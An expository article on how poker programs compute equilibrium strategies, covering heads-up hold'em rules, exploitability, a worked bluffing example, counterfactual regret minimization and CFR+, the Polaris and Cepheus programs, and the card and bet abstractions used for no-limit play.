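# Libratus and heads-up no-limit poker: how a program that computes its strategy during play differs from a fixed equilibrium strategy

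## Poker with two players: the rules, equilibrium strategies and exploitability

Libratus is a computer program that plays heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which a player may bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon University, and in January 2017 it beat four professionals who specialise in the game. Earlier programs, which played a simpler kind of poker, computed a complete strategy before play and looked up every move in it. Libratus stored only part of its strategy and computed the rest during each hand.

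Programs had already beaten the best humans at checkers, chess and Go, but in those games both players can see the whole board. Poker is an imperfect-information game because players cannot see each other's cards. As a result, Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. Opponents can tell how strong a hand is when a player who never bluffs makes a bet, and they soon start calling a player who always bluffs.

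### The rules

A hand is one deal played to its end, and a match is a long series of hands between the same two players, who take turns as dealer. Before the deal, the dealer must put a bet called the small blind into the pot, and the other player must put in the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards.

Four betting rounds follow. The first, the preflop, takes place when only the private cards have been dealt. Three public cards are then dealt face up on the table for the second round (the flop), a fourth for the third round (the turn) and a fifth for the last (the river). The dealer acts first on the preflop and second in every later round. If both players are still in after the river, they show their private cards. Each makes the best five-card combination from their own two cards and the five on the table. The better combination wins the pot, and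 the players split it if they tie.

A player has up to three options on each turn. Folding gives up the pot and ends the hand with no cards shown. Calling matches the opponent's bet and normally ends the betting round. Raising matches the bet and adds more, so the opponent must respond. When there is no bet to match, a call is known as a check and a raise as a bet. For example, suppose the blinds are 50 and 100, the dealer raises to 300 and the other player calls, making a pot of 600. On the flop, the other player checks, the dealer bets 400, and the other player folds. The dealer wins 300 chips from the other player.

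Limit and no-limit poker differ only in the betting. In heads-up limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of each bet and allow at most four bets per round, counting the big blind as the first bet before the flop (Johanson, 2013, *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*). A player therefore never has more than three options. In no-limit, a player may bet any whole number of chips from a minimum up to the entire stack (going all-in). The minimum is the big blind, or the size of the previous bet or raise if there has been one in that round. With a stack of 20,000 chips and a big blind of 100, the dealer can choose from almost 20,000 different raises at the first decision.

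Researchers use blinds of 50 and 100 and stacks of 20,000, or 200 big blinds. Both stacks return to 20,000 after every hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on another poker program of the same period, explains that this reset makes each hand an independent sample of the same game.

Results are measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/g. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 thousandths as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, an average of 750 mbb/g. Professionals consider 50 mbb/g a sizable winning margin. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is 5 chips a hand. Because a player can win or lose 20,000 chips in a single hand, it takes a great many hands to tell skill from luck.

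### Strategy, equilibrium and exploitability

On the river a player can see seven cards, which leaves 45 unseen and 990 possible pairs for the opponent to hold. These 990 situations form an information set, a group of game states that a player cannot tell apart when it is time to act. The player therefore has to act the same way in all of them.

A strategy gives a probability to each available action at every information set, including those that may never come up. It usually has to mix actions, because an opponent could more easily infer a player's cards if the player always did the same thing with the same cards. A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against one particular opposing strategy. The best responder knows every probability in the opponent's strategy but not the opponent's private cards.

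A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. The exploitability of a strategy is how much more it loses to a best response than an equilibrium strategy would.

In symbols, and nearly in the notation of Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, let $\sigma_i(I,a)$ be the probability that player $i$ takes action $a$ at information set $I$, and let $u_i(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ be that player's expected payoff when the two strategies meet. Poker between two players is zero-sum, which means that one player's win is the other's loss: $u_1=-u_2$. A best response to $\sigma_1$ satisfies

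$$u_2(\sigma_1,BR(\sigma_1))=\max_{\sigma_2'}u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2').$$

A pair $(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$u_1(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)\ge u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2^*)\quad\text{and}\quad u_2(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)\ge u_2(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2')$$

for all alternatives $\sigma_1'$ and $\sigma_2'$. The exploitability of $\sigma_1$ is

$$exp(\sigma_1)=u_1(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)-u_1(\sigma_1,BR(\sigma_1)).$$

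In large games, programs only approximate an equilibrium. A pair of strategies is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by changing only their own strategy.

An equilibrium strategy is useful in practice because the game is zero-sum. Let $v$ be player 1's payoff at equilibrium. Player 2 cannot gain by changing strategy alone, so $u_2(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2)\le -v$ for every $\sigma_2$. Since $u_1=-u_2$, it follows that $u_1(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2)\ge v$, so player 1 earns at least $v$ against any opponent. The two seats in hold'em are not equally good, and Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) proved in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* that the dealer has the advantage in the limit game. But the players swap seats after each hand, which cancels the advantage, so someone who plays an equilibrium strategy in both seats at worst breaks even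 in the long run. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy has no such guarantee.

A strategy can be easy to exploit without losing matches. Moravčík and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option a third of the time will tie, on average, with a player who almost always picks rock, but the second player would lose almost every game to an opponent who always picks paper. In poker, Act1 and Slumbot, two programs that finished next to each other in a computer poker competition, came within 20 mbb/g of one another in direct play, but in a test that searches for weaknesses, Act1 was about 1,300 mbb/g less exploitable.

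### A bluff worked out

A game with a single bet shows where these probabilities come from. The pot holds 1 chip, half from each player. The bettor is equally likely to have unbeatable or worthless cards, and knows which. The caller always holds something in between. The bettor may bet 1 chip or check. After a check, both players show their cards. After a bet, the caller may call or fold. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, solve this situation with a ten-card deck in which the bettor gets a 10 or a 1.

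With unbeatable cards the bettor should always bet, because a check wins 1 and a bet wins 1 or 2. What remains is how often to bet with worthless cards. Let $b$ be that probability and $c$ the probability that the caller calls. Count the bettor's earnings from this point on, treating the half chip already in the pot as gone. Unbeatable cards earn $1+c$ on average. A bluff wins 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls, which averages $1-2c$, and a check with worthless cards earns nothing. Altogether the bettor earns

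$$E(b,c)=\tfrac12(1+c)+\tfrac12 b(1-2c)=\tfrac34-\left(b-\tfrac12\right)\left(c-\tfrac12\right).$$

If the bettor bluffs with half the worthless cards, the last term is zero, so the bettor's average winnings don't depend on what the caller does. Against someone who always folds, the bettor bets three times in four and wins 1 each time, for an average of 0.75. Against someone who always calls, the unbeatable cards win 2 half the time, which adds 1.0, and the bluffs lose 1 a quarter of the time, which subtracts 0.25, so the average is also 0.75.

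| Bettor's earnings | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Bluffs with half the worthless cards | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always bluffs | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The middle row and the middle column together are the equilibrium. A bettor who always bluffs earns 1.0 against an opponent who always folds but only 0.5 against one who always calls. That is 0.25 below the equilibrium value of 0.75, so the exploitability of always bluffing is 0.25. When the bettor plays the equilibrium strategy, two bets in three come from unbeatable cards. A call risks 1 to win 2 and succeeds one time in three, so its expected value is zero and the caller has no reason to prefer calling or folding. The caller still has to call half the time, because any other frequency would give the bettor a reason to bluff always or never.

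The bluffing and calling frequencies both depend on the size of the bet. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) gives the general solution, which goes back to Ankenman and Chen. For a bet of $x$ into a pot of 1, the bettor bluffs with a fraction $x/(1+x)$ of the worthless cards and the caller calls with probability $1/(1+x)$. So the right calling frequency is two thirds against a bet of half the pot, a half against a bet the size of the pot, and a third against a bet of twice the pot. A player who responds to a large bet with the correct probabilities for a small one is therefore making a mistake.

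### Playing safe or exploiting the opponent

The equilibrium bettor earns 0.75 from a caller who always folds, but could earn 1.0 by always bluffing. Suppose the bettor suspects that another caller calls only 30% of the time. If that is right, always bluffing earns 0.85. But if the caller actually calls every bet, or notices the bluffing and starts to, the bettor earns only 0.5. Compared with the 0.75 from equilibrium play, the bettor could therefore gain 0.10 or lose 0.25.

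Brown and Sandholm treat this as the general problem with exploitation, since a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit a mistake becomes exploitable too. For that reason Libratus, to a first approximation, did not try to exploit its opponents. It could still profit from their errors, because an equilibrium strategy gains whenever the opponent makes a play that is simply bad, even if the player using it doesn't detect the mistake. In the example, a bettor who checks even the unbeatable cards earns 0.5 against the equilibrium caller instead of 0.75.

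Safe opponent exploitation is a middle course in which a player deviates from equilibrium to exploit an opponent, but only as far as it can while still guaranteeing itself the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, observe that this has worked in small games whose equilibrium is typically known in advance. For no-limit hold'em, where programs have only approximate equilibria, they propose a weaker guarantee, the worst-case payoff of the player's own approximate strategy.

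Against weak opponents, an equilibrium strategy may win much less than a strategy that exploits their mistakes. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program that takes into account all the earlier hands against its current opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, it won roughly 1,000 mbb/g from a set of deliberately flawed opponents, while a comparison program trained only against versions of itself won about 500. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards, the figures were about 380 and 30. However, these games are tiny, and the flawed opponents never adapted, which removes most of the risk that the bettor took above. Ganzfried describes the usual compromise, which is to start with an equilibrium strategy and depart from it only once there is good evidence about the opponent.

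Even a player who sticks to equilibrium still has some choices. If the bettor in the example has a stack of 2 and can bet 1 or 2, the bettor never bets 1 at equilibrium. If the bettor does bet 1, the caller can call with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and still be playing an equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried argues for 5/9, assuming the opponent is as rational as possible apart from this one mistake.

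The two probabilities in the bluffing example were calculated without a model of the opponent, and the same is possible for an equilibrium strategy in any two-player zero-sum game. A program's designers can therefore compute the strategy before the first hand and store it as a list of probabilities, one for each action at each information set. Even an opponent who had the list could not push the program's expected earnings below the value of the game. Bowling and colleagues computed and stored such a list for heads-up limit hold'em, near enough to equilibrium to count as a solution, but the no-limit game is far too large for one.

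Libratus began its match against the professionals with only part of its strategy computed, and computed the rest during play. How does this differ from playing a fixed strategy, and how much of an equilibrium strategy's guarantee can such a program keep?

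## Limit hold'em, 2003 to 2015: one complete strategy computed before play

A program called Cepheus stores the strategy that counts as a solution of heads-up limit hold'em. The strategy took twelve years of work, most of it at the University of Alberta. In 1997 the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote that researchers were "nowhere close" to solving a game as large as real poker and would probably never do it. Bowling and colleagues quote them in the paper that announced the solution.

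### Linear programs

An equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is the solution to a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The oldest way to set one up is to list every deterministic strategy (a complete set of choices with no mixing) and tabulate the payoff for every pairing of the two players' strategies. This works for Kuhn poker, which has only 12 information sets, but the table soon becomes too large to use. Leduc hold'em has 288 information sets and more than $10^{86}$ deterministic strategies.

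The sequence form avoids this explosion by changing the variables from whole strategies to the probabilities that a player makes each possible series of their own actions. The number of such series grows only in proportion to the size of the game. The idea dates from 1962 but became well known in the 1990s through Koller and Nimrod Megiddo.

In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, Billings, Burch and colleagues (2003) computed approximate equilibrium strategies for limit hold'em. The full game has about $10^{18}$ states, far too many to solve with a linear program, so they merged similar situations to make smaller games, called abstractions, with about $10^7$ states each, and solved those. The resulting programs beat strong human players and were competitive against world-class ones. One of them, PsOpti4, became the core of the University of Alberta's entry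 in the first Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2006.

Linear programming could not handle much larger games, because its memory use grows with the square of the number of information sets. The largest poker game anyone had solved without approximation was Rhode Island hold'em, a research game with about 4 million information sets, which Andrew Gilpin and Sandholm solved in 2005. Limit hold'em has more than a million times as many.

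### Counterfactual regret minimization

In 2007, *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the algorithm that replaced linear programs. In CFR, two copies of a program play against each other and gradually correct their mistakes. CFR's memory use grows only in proportion to the number of information sets.

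Regret is how much more a player would have earned, in hindsight, by doing something else. CFR keeps a running total of regret for every action at every information set. It starts with strategies that choose at random and then repeats four steps:

1. At each information set, work out what each action would be worth against the opponent's current strategy.
2. Subtract the value of the player's current mix of actions. The difference is the regret for that action on this iteration, and it goes into the running total.
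3. Set new probabilities for the next iteration in proportion to the positive totals. This rule is called regret matching.
4. Add the strategy just used to a running average.

The value in the first step is a counterfactual value. For player $i$, information set $I$ and action $a$ it is

$$v_i(I,a)=\sum_{z}\pi_{-i}(z)\,\pi_i(z\mid I,a)\,u_i(z),$$

where the sum runs over all the ways $z$ in which the hand can end after that action. The factor $\pi_{-i}(z)$ is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to $z$, and $\pi_i(z\mid I,a)$ is the probability that the player's own later choices do. The player's earlier choices do not appear, so the formula treats the player as having tried to get to $I$. Without this, a program that had stopped reaching some situation would also stop learning how to play it.

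After $T$ iterations the total regret for an action is

$$R^T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(v_i^t(I,a)-\sum_b\sigma_i^t(I,b)\,v_i^t(I,b)\Big),$$

and regret matching sets

$$\sigma_i^{T+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(R^T(I,a),0)}{\sum_b\max(R^T(I,b),0)}.$$

If no total is positive, all actions get the same probability.

Suppose that after some iterations the totals at one information set are +3 for calling, +1 for raising and −2 for folding. The positive totals add up to 4, so on the next iteration the program calls with probability 3/4, raises with probability 1/4 and never folds.

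Reducing regret separately at each information set is enough to reduce it for the whole game. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. They also proved that the average regret per iteration shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of iterations, $T$, halves the bound.

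If both players have low regret, their average strategies form a near-equilibrium. Suppose each player's average regret is at most $\epsilon$ and player 1 has won $u$ per iteration on average. Then no single strategy would have won player 1 more than $u+\epsilon$ per iteration against the strategies player 2 used. A strategy wins the same amount on average against those strategies in turn as it does against their average, so nobody can win more than $u+\epsilon$ from player 2's average strategy. By the same reasoning, player 1's average strategy wins at least $u-\epsilon$ against anyone. These limits differ by $2\epsilon$, so when both players use their average strategies, neither can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by switching alone.

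The guarantee covers the average strategies, not those from the last iteration, which can keep changing in response to each other indefinitely. In a game with several moves, the guarantee holds only if the average at each information set gives more weight to iterations in which the player was more likely to reach it.

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on an abstraction of limit hold'em that kept all the betting but sorted the cards into ten groups per round. The abstraction had 57 million information sets and $1.65\times10^{12}$ states, about a hundred times as many as any poker abstraction solved before. To save time, they sampled one deal per iteration instead of going through all of them. After two billion iterations, which took just under 14 days on four processors, the average strategy was exploitable for only 2.2 mbb/g within the abstraction. In the full game, it beat PsOpti4 by 55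 mbb/g.

How exploitable it was in the full game was another matter, and in 2007 nobody could compute that.

### Polaris against professionals

The Alberta group used CFR to build Polaris, which played professionals in 2007 and 2008. Both events used duplicate poker to reduce luck. Two professionals play in separate rooms against separate copies of the program, and the professional's cards in one room go to the program in the other. The two results are added together, so a run of good cards helps both sides.

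Polaris's first opponents were Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, who played four matches of 500 duplicate hands. A lead of less than 25 big blinds counted as a draw. Polaris drew the first match, won the second and lost the other two. According to the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, the humans finished $395 ahead with a big blind of $10. Over 3,990 hands, that is about 10 mbb/g.

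This margin was too small to show that the humans were better. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) gives the standard deviation of results between strong limit hold'em players as about 5,000 mbb/g for an ordinary hand and 1,800 mbb/g for a duplicate hand. The standard error over the whole event was therefore about 40 mbb/g, four times the humans' lead.

In 2008 Polaris played seven specialists from a poker coaching site, two matches online and four in Las Vegas. Michael Bowling, the group's leader, recalled in the University of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence takes home the pot at the poker table* that Polaris was behind with two matches to go. It won both and finished with three wins, two losses and a draw. This was the first time a program had beaten professionals in a meaningful poker match. The match totals that Johanson gives add up to 195 big blinds over 6,000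 hands, or about 33 mbb/g, with a standard error of about the same size.

One of the Las Vegas matches shows how much luck the duplicate format removes. Harris (2008), in *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch*, reports that Mark Newhouse won $251,500 while IJay Palansky, playing the opposite cards, lost $307,500. The big blind was $1,000, so Polaris gained only 56 big blinds overall, although each session ended with one side more than 250 big blinds ahead.

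Johanson, who worked on Polaris, later reanalysed the hands with a method that removes much more of the luck by using the program's known probabilities to account for other private cards it could have held. The results favoured Polaris in all four matches of 2007, with statistical significance in three, and in four of the five 2008 matches with complete records. On this evidence, Polaris was probably already the better player in 2007, the year it lost.

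In 2008 Polaris had five strategies, named after colours, and chose among them during each match by estimating from the hands so far which would do best against the opponent's recent play. Pink was an approximate equilibrium. To make the other four more aggressive, the group ran CFR on games with slightly altered payoffs. For Orange, for example, the winner of a hand received 7% extra. The idea came partly from the 2007 event, where an aggressive strategy had produced Polaris's only win. Laak and Eslami found that strategy harder to play against than the equilibrium strategy, even though the equilibrium strategy came from an abstraction four times as large.

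Polaris in 2008 did not use a single fixed strategy for the whole match. It had five, all computed by CFR before the first hand, and during play it only chose which of them to look up. Harris wrongly describes CFR as a way of adjusting to hands that Polaris had lost.

### Measuring the worst case

Finding a strategy's exploitability requires computing a best response to it. The usual method visits every state of the game once, which would take ten years for the $9.17\times10^{17}$ states of limit hold'em at three billion states a second.

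Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut the time needed to compute a best response to about a day. Their method steps through the public cards and bets, handling all of a player's possible private cards together at each point. This saves work because the opponent cannot see those cards and so plays the same way whichever they are. At the end of a hand, the method ranks the possible holdings by strength and computes all their values in one pass down the list, instead of comparing every pair. It also treats deals that differ only in their suits as one. The remaining computation splits into 24,570 independent pieces, which 72 processors can share.

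The best program measured from the 2010 competition was exploitable for 135 mbb/g, well over twice the 50 mbb/g that a professional hopes to win.

They also found that solving an abstraction more exactly could make a strategy worse. As CFR ran, exploitability within the abstraction kept falling, but exploitability in the full game fell at first and then slowly rose, because the strategy was adapting to peculiarities of the abstraction. Surprisingly, all four of Polaris's aggressive strategies were slightly less exploitable than an ordinary equilibrium of the same abstraction, perhaps because the altered payoffs happened to hide some of the abstraction's errors.

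This ruled out solving larger and larger abstractions, which had seemed the natural route to a solution. The group next tried CFR-BR, an algorithm that looks for the least exploitable strategy an abstraction allows. It reduced exploitability to 37 mbb/g, but Johanson writes that the trend suggested reaching 1 mbb/g would require an abstraction as large as the game itself. Another algorithm, CFR-D, used no abstraction and saved memory by solving the game in parts, but it needed too much computing time.

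### CFR+

The algorithm that finally worked came from Oskari Tammelin, an independent programmer in Finland. CFR+ differs from CFR mainly in one small respect, which is that it resets a negative total to zero after every iteration. If $\Delta R^t(a)$ is the regret for action $a$ on iteration $t$, CFR+ stores

$$Q^t(a)=\max\big(Q^{t-1}(a)+\Delta R^t(a),\,0\big)$$

and sets the probabilities in proportion to $Q$.

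In the earlier example, the totals were +3 for calling, +1 for raising and −2 for folding. CFR+ would store the folding total as 0, which leaves the probabilities on the next iteration unchanged at 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If the opponent's strategy has changed so that calling and raising are now worth −1 each and folding is worth 0, the current mix is worth −1. Folding then has a regret of +1, and the other two actions have a regret of 0.

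| Iterations after the change | CFR totals (call, raise, fold) | Chance of folding next | CFR+ totals (call, raise, fold) | Chance of folding next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, −2 | 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3, 1, −1 | 0 | 3, 1, 1 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 0 | 0 | | |
| 3 | 3, 1, 1 | 1/5 | | |

CFR+ starts folding after one iteration. If the values stay the same, CFR needs three, because its accumulated regret for folding must first rise from −2 to above zero. In a long computation, CFR's accumulated regrets can fall very far below zero.

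The reset does not weaken the guarantee. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, proved that the regret of CFR+ obeys the same limit as that of CFR. Resetting a total can only raise it, so $Q$ is never below the true regret, and it is enough to limit $Q$. Let $L$ be the largest possible difference between the values of two actions, and $|A|$ the number of actions. Squaring the new totals and adding them up gives

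$$\sum_a Q^t(a)^2\le\sum_a Q^{t-1}(a)^2+2\sum_a Q^{t-1}(a)\,\Delta R^t(a)+\sum_a\Delta R^t(a)^2.$$

The middle sum is zero because the probabilities are proportional to $Q^{t-1}$ and the average regret of the actions, weighted by their probabilities, is always zero. Each term of the last sum is at most $L^2$. The sum of squares therefore grows by at most $|A|L^2$ per iteration, and after $T$ iterations no total can exceed $L\sqrt{|A|T}$.

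CFR+ also works through the whole game on every iteration instead of sampling, updates the two players in turn instead of together, and gives later iterations more weight in the average.

In practice, CFR+ converges much faster than its theoretical guarantee. Tammelin and colleagues tried both algorithms on random games in which each player picks one of 1,000 options. CFR+ reached an exploitability of 0.0001 in 331 iterations, while CFR had not reached it after 10,000. They could explain this only in part. They proved that, unlike ordinary regret matching, the new rule keeps regret low even against a player who switches actions a few times. The latest strategy in CFR+ also usually approaches equilibrium by itself, although this had not been proved. Libratus later used a form of CFR+ to calculate its strategy during play.

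### The Cepheus computation

Heads-up limit hold'em has $3.19\times10^{14}$ information sets. Many of them differ only in their suits, which have no ranking in poker. Before the flop, for instance, the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards reduce to 169 types. Counting equivalent situations once leaves $1.38\times10^{13}$ information sets. Both numbers appear in the literature as the size of the game.

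Even the smaller number is several hundred times the size of any abstraction solved before. At four bytes per value, the regrets and the average strategy would take up 262 TB. The team reduced this by rounding the values to whole numbers and storing similar situations next to each other. A program could then predict each value from the ones before it and store only the errors, which compress well. This cut the storage for the regrets by a factor of about 13. The average strategy would have needed another 6 TB, but it proved more exploitable than the latest strategy, so the team discarded it. The final computation used 10.9 TB of disk space.

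The computation ran on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. One computer handled play up to the end of the flop betting. The other 199 shared the 110,565 subgames that follow, one for each combination of flop cards and betting (1,755 distinct flops times 63 betting sequences). A subgame is the rest of the hand after certain public cards and bets, including every possible pair of private cards. On each iteration, the first computer sent out the probabilities that each player would reach each subgame with each pair of private cards, and the others sent back the value of each pair.

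An iteration took about an hour. After 1,579 iterations, 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computing, the exploitability of the strategy was 0.986 mbb/g.

The result also gave bounds on the dealer's advantage. Against any opponent, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g on average as dealer and loses at most 89.7 mbb/g in the other seat, so the value of the game to the dealer lies between those two figures.

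### What "essentially solved" means

Victor Allis, who solved Connect Four, distinguished three grades of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved when its value is known, weakly solved when a strategy that achieves this value from the start of the game is also known, and strongly solved when such a strategy is known for every legal position. The strongest grade does not apply to poker, because the value of a position in the middle of a hand depends on which private cards each player is likely to have, which in turn depends on the strategies that led there.

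Cepheus does not quite meet the second grade either, because its exploitability is not zero. Bowling and colleagues therefore call a game essentially weakly solved if a person playing for a lifetime could not establish, with 95% confidence, that the strategy falls short of an exact solution.

They imagine someone who plays a perfect best response for 70 years, 12 hours a day without a day off, at 200 hands an hour. This comes to

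$$200\times12\times365\times70\approx61.3\text{ million hands}.$$

The standard deviation of a single hand is about 5 big blinds. Over $n$ hands, the standard deviation of the average result is $5/\sqrt{n}$, and one time in twenty the average falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value. A player whose true advantage is exactly

$$\frac{1.64\times5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}}\approx0.00105\text{ big blinds per hand}$$

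would thus have a one in twenty chance of ending this lifetime no better than even. That is 1.05 mbb/g, which the team rounded down to a threshold of 1. Against Cepheus, at 0.986, the same calculation gives the perfect opponent about a 6% chance of finishing behind.

The threshold is a convention based on how fast humans play. A computer that knew the best response and played a thousand hands a second would need less than a day to detect the flaw, though the flaw is worth only a tenth of a big blind per hundred hands.

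### Exploitability against match results

Cepheus's essentially optimal strategy also allowed a new kind of test of older programs. Bowling and colleagues had Cepheus play a million duplicate hands against each of its predecessors, except PsOpti4, which was too slow and played only 20,000. The university used the name Hyperborean for its competition entries.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
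|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 (2003) | not measured | 74.9 ± 23.7 |
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus (2014) | 0.986 | 0 |

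The exploitability given for Polaris 2008 is that of Pink, its equilibrium strategy. A best response would win 235 mbb/g from Pink, but Cepheus won only 22. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than Pink did, although it was almost twice as exploitable. Its designers had solved an abstraction in fragments, a technique called strategy grafting. This let them use a much finer abstraction, which improved ordinary play, but nothing ensured that the combined fragments would be hard to exploit. CFR-BR and Hyperborean 2011 used the same abstraction and lost about equally to Cepheus, although Hyperborean 2011 was nearly three times as exploitable.

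The two columns differ so much because they involve different opponents. A best response exploits every weakness in a strategy, while Cepheus plays the same way against everyone. A program can bluff far too often in some situation without losing anything to Cepheus, just as the caller in the bluffing example earned the same with any calling frequency. The program loses money from this error only against an opponent who changes strategy to exploit it.

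Match results are also noisy. Over 100,000 ordinary hands, the 95% margin of error is 31 mbb/g, which is more than Cepheus won from any program in the table except PsOpti4.

Measures other than exploitability also matter. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent who didn't already know the whole strategy could win anything like 135 mbb/g from the best program of 2010. In that year's competition, a program with an exploitability of 399 mbb/g won the event that rewarded total winnings against all the entrants. Davis (2015) proposed testing strategies against opponents that adapt but have only limited power to exploit. A claim to have solved a game, however, requires knowing the strategy's worst case, which no series of matches can establish.

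### Playing from a stored strategy

After the solution appeared, the team put Cepheus on a website where anyone could play against it. Over two years, visitors played 3.6 million hands and lost an average of 170 mbb/g. Most of them were probably not strong players, and the highest scorers might just have been lucky. Bowling and colleagues therefore ranked the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands by their results on half of their hands, then measured their losses on the other half. The weakest fifth lost 225 mbb/g and the strongest fifth lost 87 mbb/g.

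Visitors could also look up what Cepheus would do in any situation, and some of its choices bear on old arguments among players. As dealer, Cepheus just calls at its first decision only 0.06% of the time, which supports the usual advice to raise or fold. It also almost never makes the last permitted raise before the flop, even with a pair of aces, whereas some strong players do so with many different hands. When it isn't the dealer, it plays more hands than most people do. Other equilibrium strategies might differ on these points.

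The figure of 0.986 mbb/g also depends on the strategy being complete. The best-response calculation uses the probabilities at every information set, including those that no match will ever reach, and Cepheus had all of them before its first hand. During play, it only looks up the probabilities for the current information set and picks an action at random according to them. Those probabilities stay the same no matter how many hands it plays against an opponent.

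## No-limit hold'em up to 2016: solving a smaller game and rounding the opponent's bets

The method that solved limit hold'em cannot solve no-limit, because no computer could go through the whole game even once. Johanson counted exactly how many information sets each game has, about $6.4\times10^{161}$ in no-limit and $3.2\times10^{14}$ in limit. The 200 computers that produced Cepheus needed about an hour for each pass through limit hold'em. At the same speed, one pass through no-limit would take about $2\times10^{147}$ hours, even if situations that differ only by swapping suits were counted once. Ordinary CFR would also need about $10^{138}$ yottabytes of memory (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes).

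The cards are the same in both games, so the difference in size comes entirely from the betting. Limit hold'em has 6,378 betting sequences that lead to a decision, and no-limit has about $10^{151}$. Johanson could count the no-limit sequences without listing them because a player's options depend only on how many chips they have left, how large a bet they face and whether they may check. He only had to count how many sequences lead to each combination of these, which took a computer nearly two days.

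Most of these sequences differ in ways that hardly matter. Between 2007 and 2013, the Annual Computer Poker Competition used three versions of the no-limit game:

| Version | Big blind (chips) | Stack (chips) | Stack (big blinds) | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | 2 | 1,000 | 500 | $7.2\times10^{72}$ |
| 2009 | 2 | 400 | 200 | $1.4\times10^{48}$ |
| From 2010 | 100 | 20,000 | 200 | $6.4\times10^{161}$ |

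The last two versions are almost the same game, since both begin with stacks of 200 big blinds. The change in 2010 only made each chip worth less, which allowed finer bets and multiplied the number of information sets by more than $10^{113}$. Johanson thought a program would gain little from distinguishing a bet of 99 from a bet of 101 when the stack is 20,000.

### Merging cards and bets

Designers of no-limit programs therefore solved an abstraction and played the solution in the real game, as designers of limit programs had done since 2003. Besides merging cards, as in limit, they now had to merge bets. *A heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em poker player* (2008), by Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen, describes Tartanian, an early program built around a betting model that kept only the most important choices.

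An action abstraction limits both players to a short list of bet sizes at each decision, usually fractions or multiples of the pot. Brown and Sandholm, in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*, describe choosing these sizes as a circular problem, because it is difficult to know which bets belong in the abstraction without first solving the game, and nobody can solve the game without first abstracting it. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* (2013), found that a program can do better when its abstraction includes a suboptimal action and omits an optimal one.

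A card abstraction sorts the possible hands into groups, and the program plays every hand in a group the same way. In Brown and Sandholm's example, a flush (five cards of one suit) with a king as its highest card is worth nearly the same as one with a queen, but they add that such distinctions may decide who wins at the highest level of play.

Tartanian7, a later program from Carnegie Mellon, shows how an algorithm can form the groups. Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing*, first sorted the 1,755 distinct flops into 60 groups. To compare two flops, they used an older abstraction that already had 5,000 groups for the flop round. With any given flop, a player can hold 1,176 different pairs of private cards, and each pair falls into one of the 5,000 groups. If four pairs fall into a certain group with the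 first flop and twelve with the second, the overlap there is four. Adding up the overlaps over all groups gives a similarity $s$, and the distance between the flops is

$$d=\frac{1176-s}{1176}.$$

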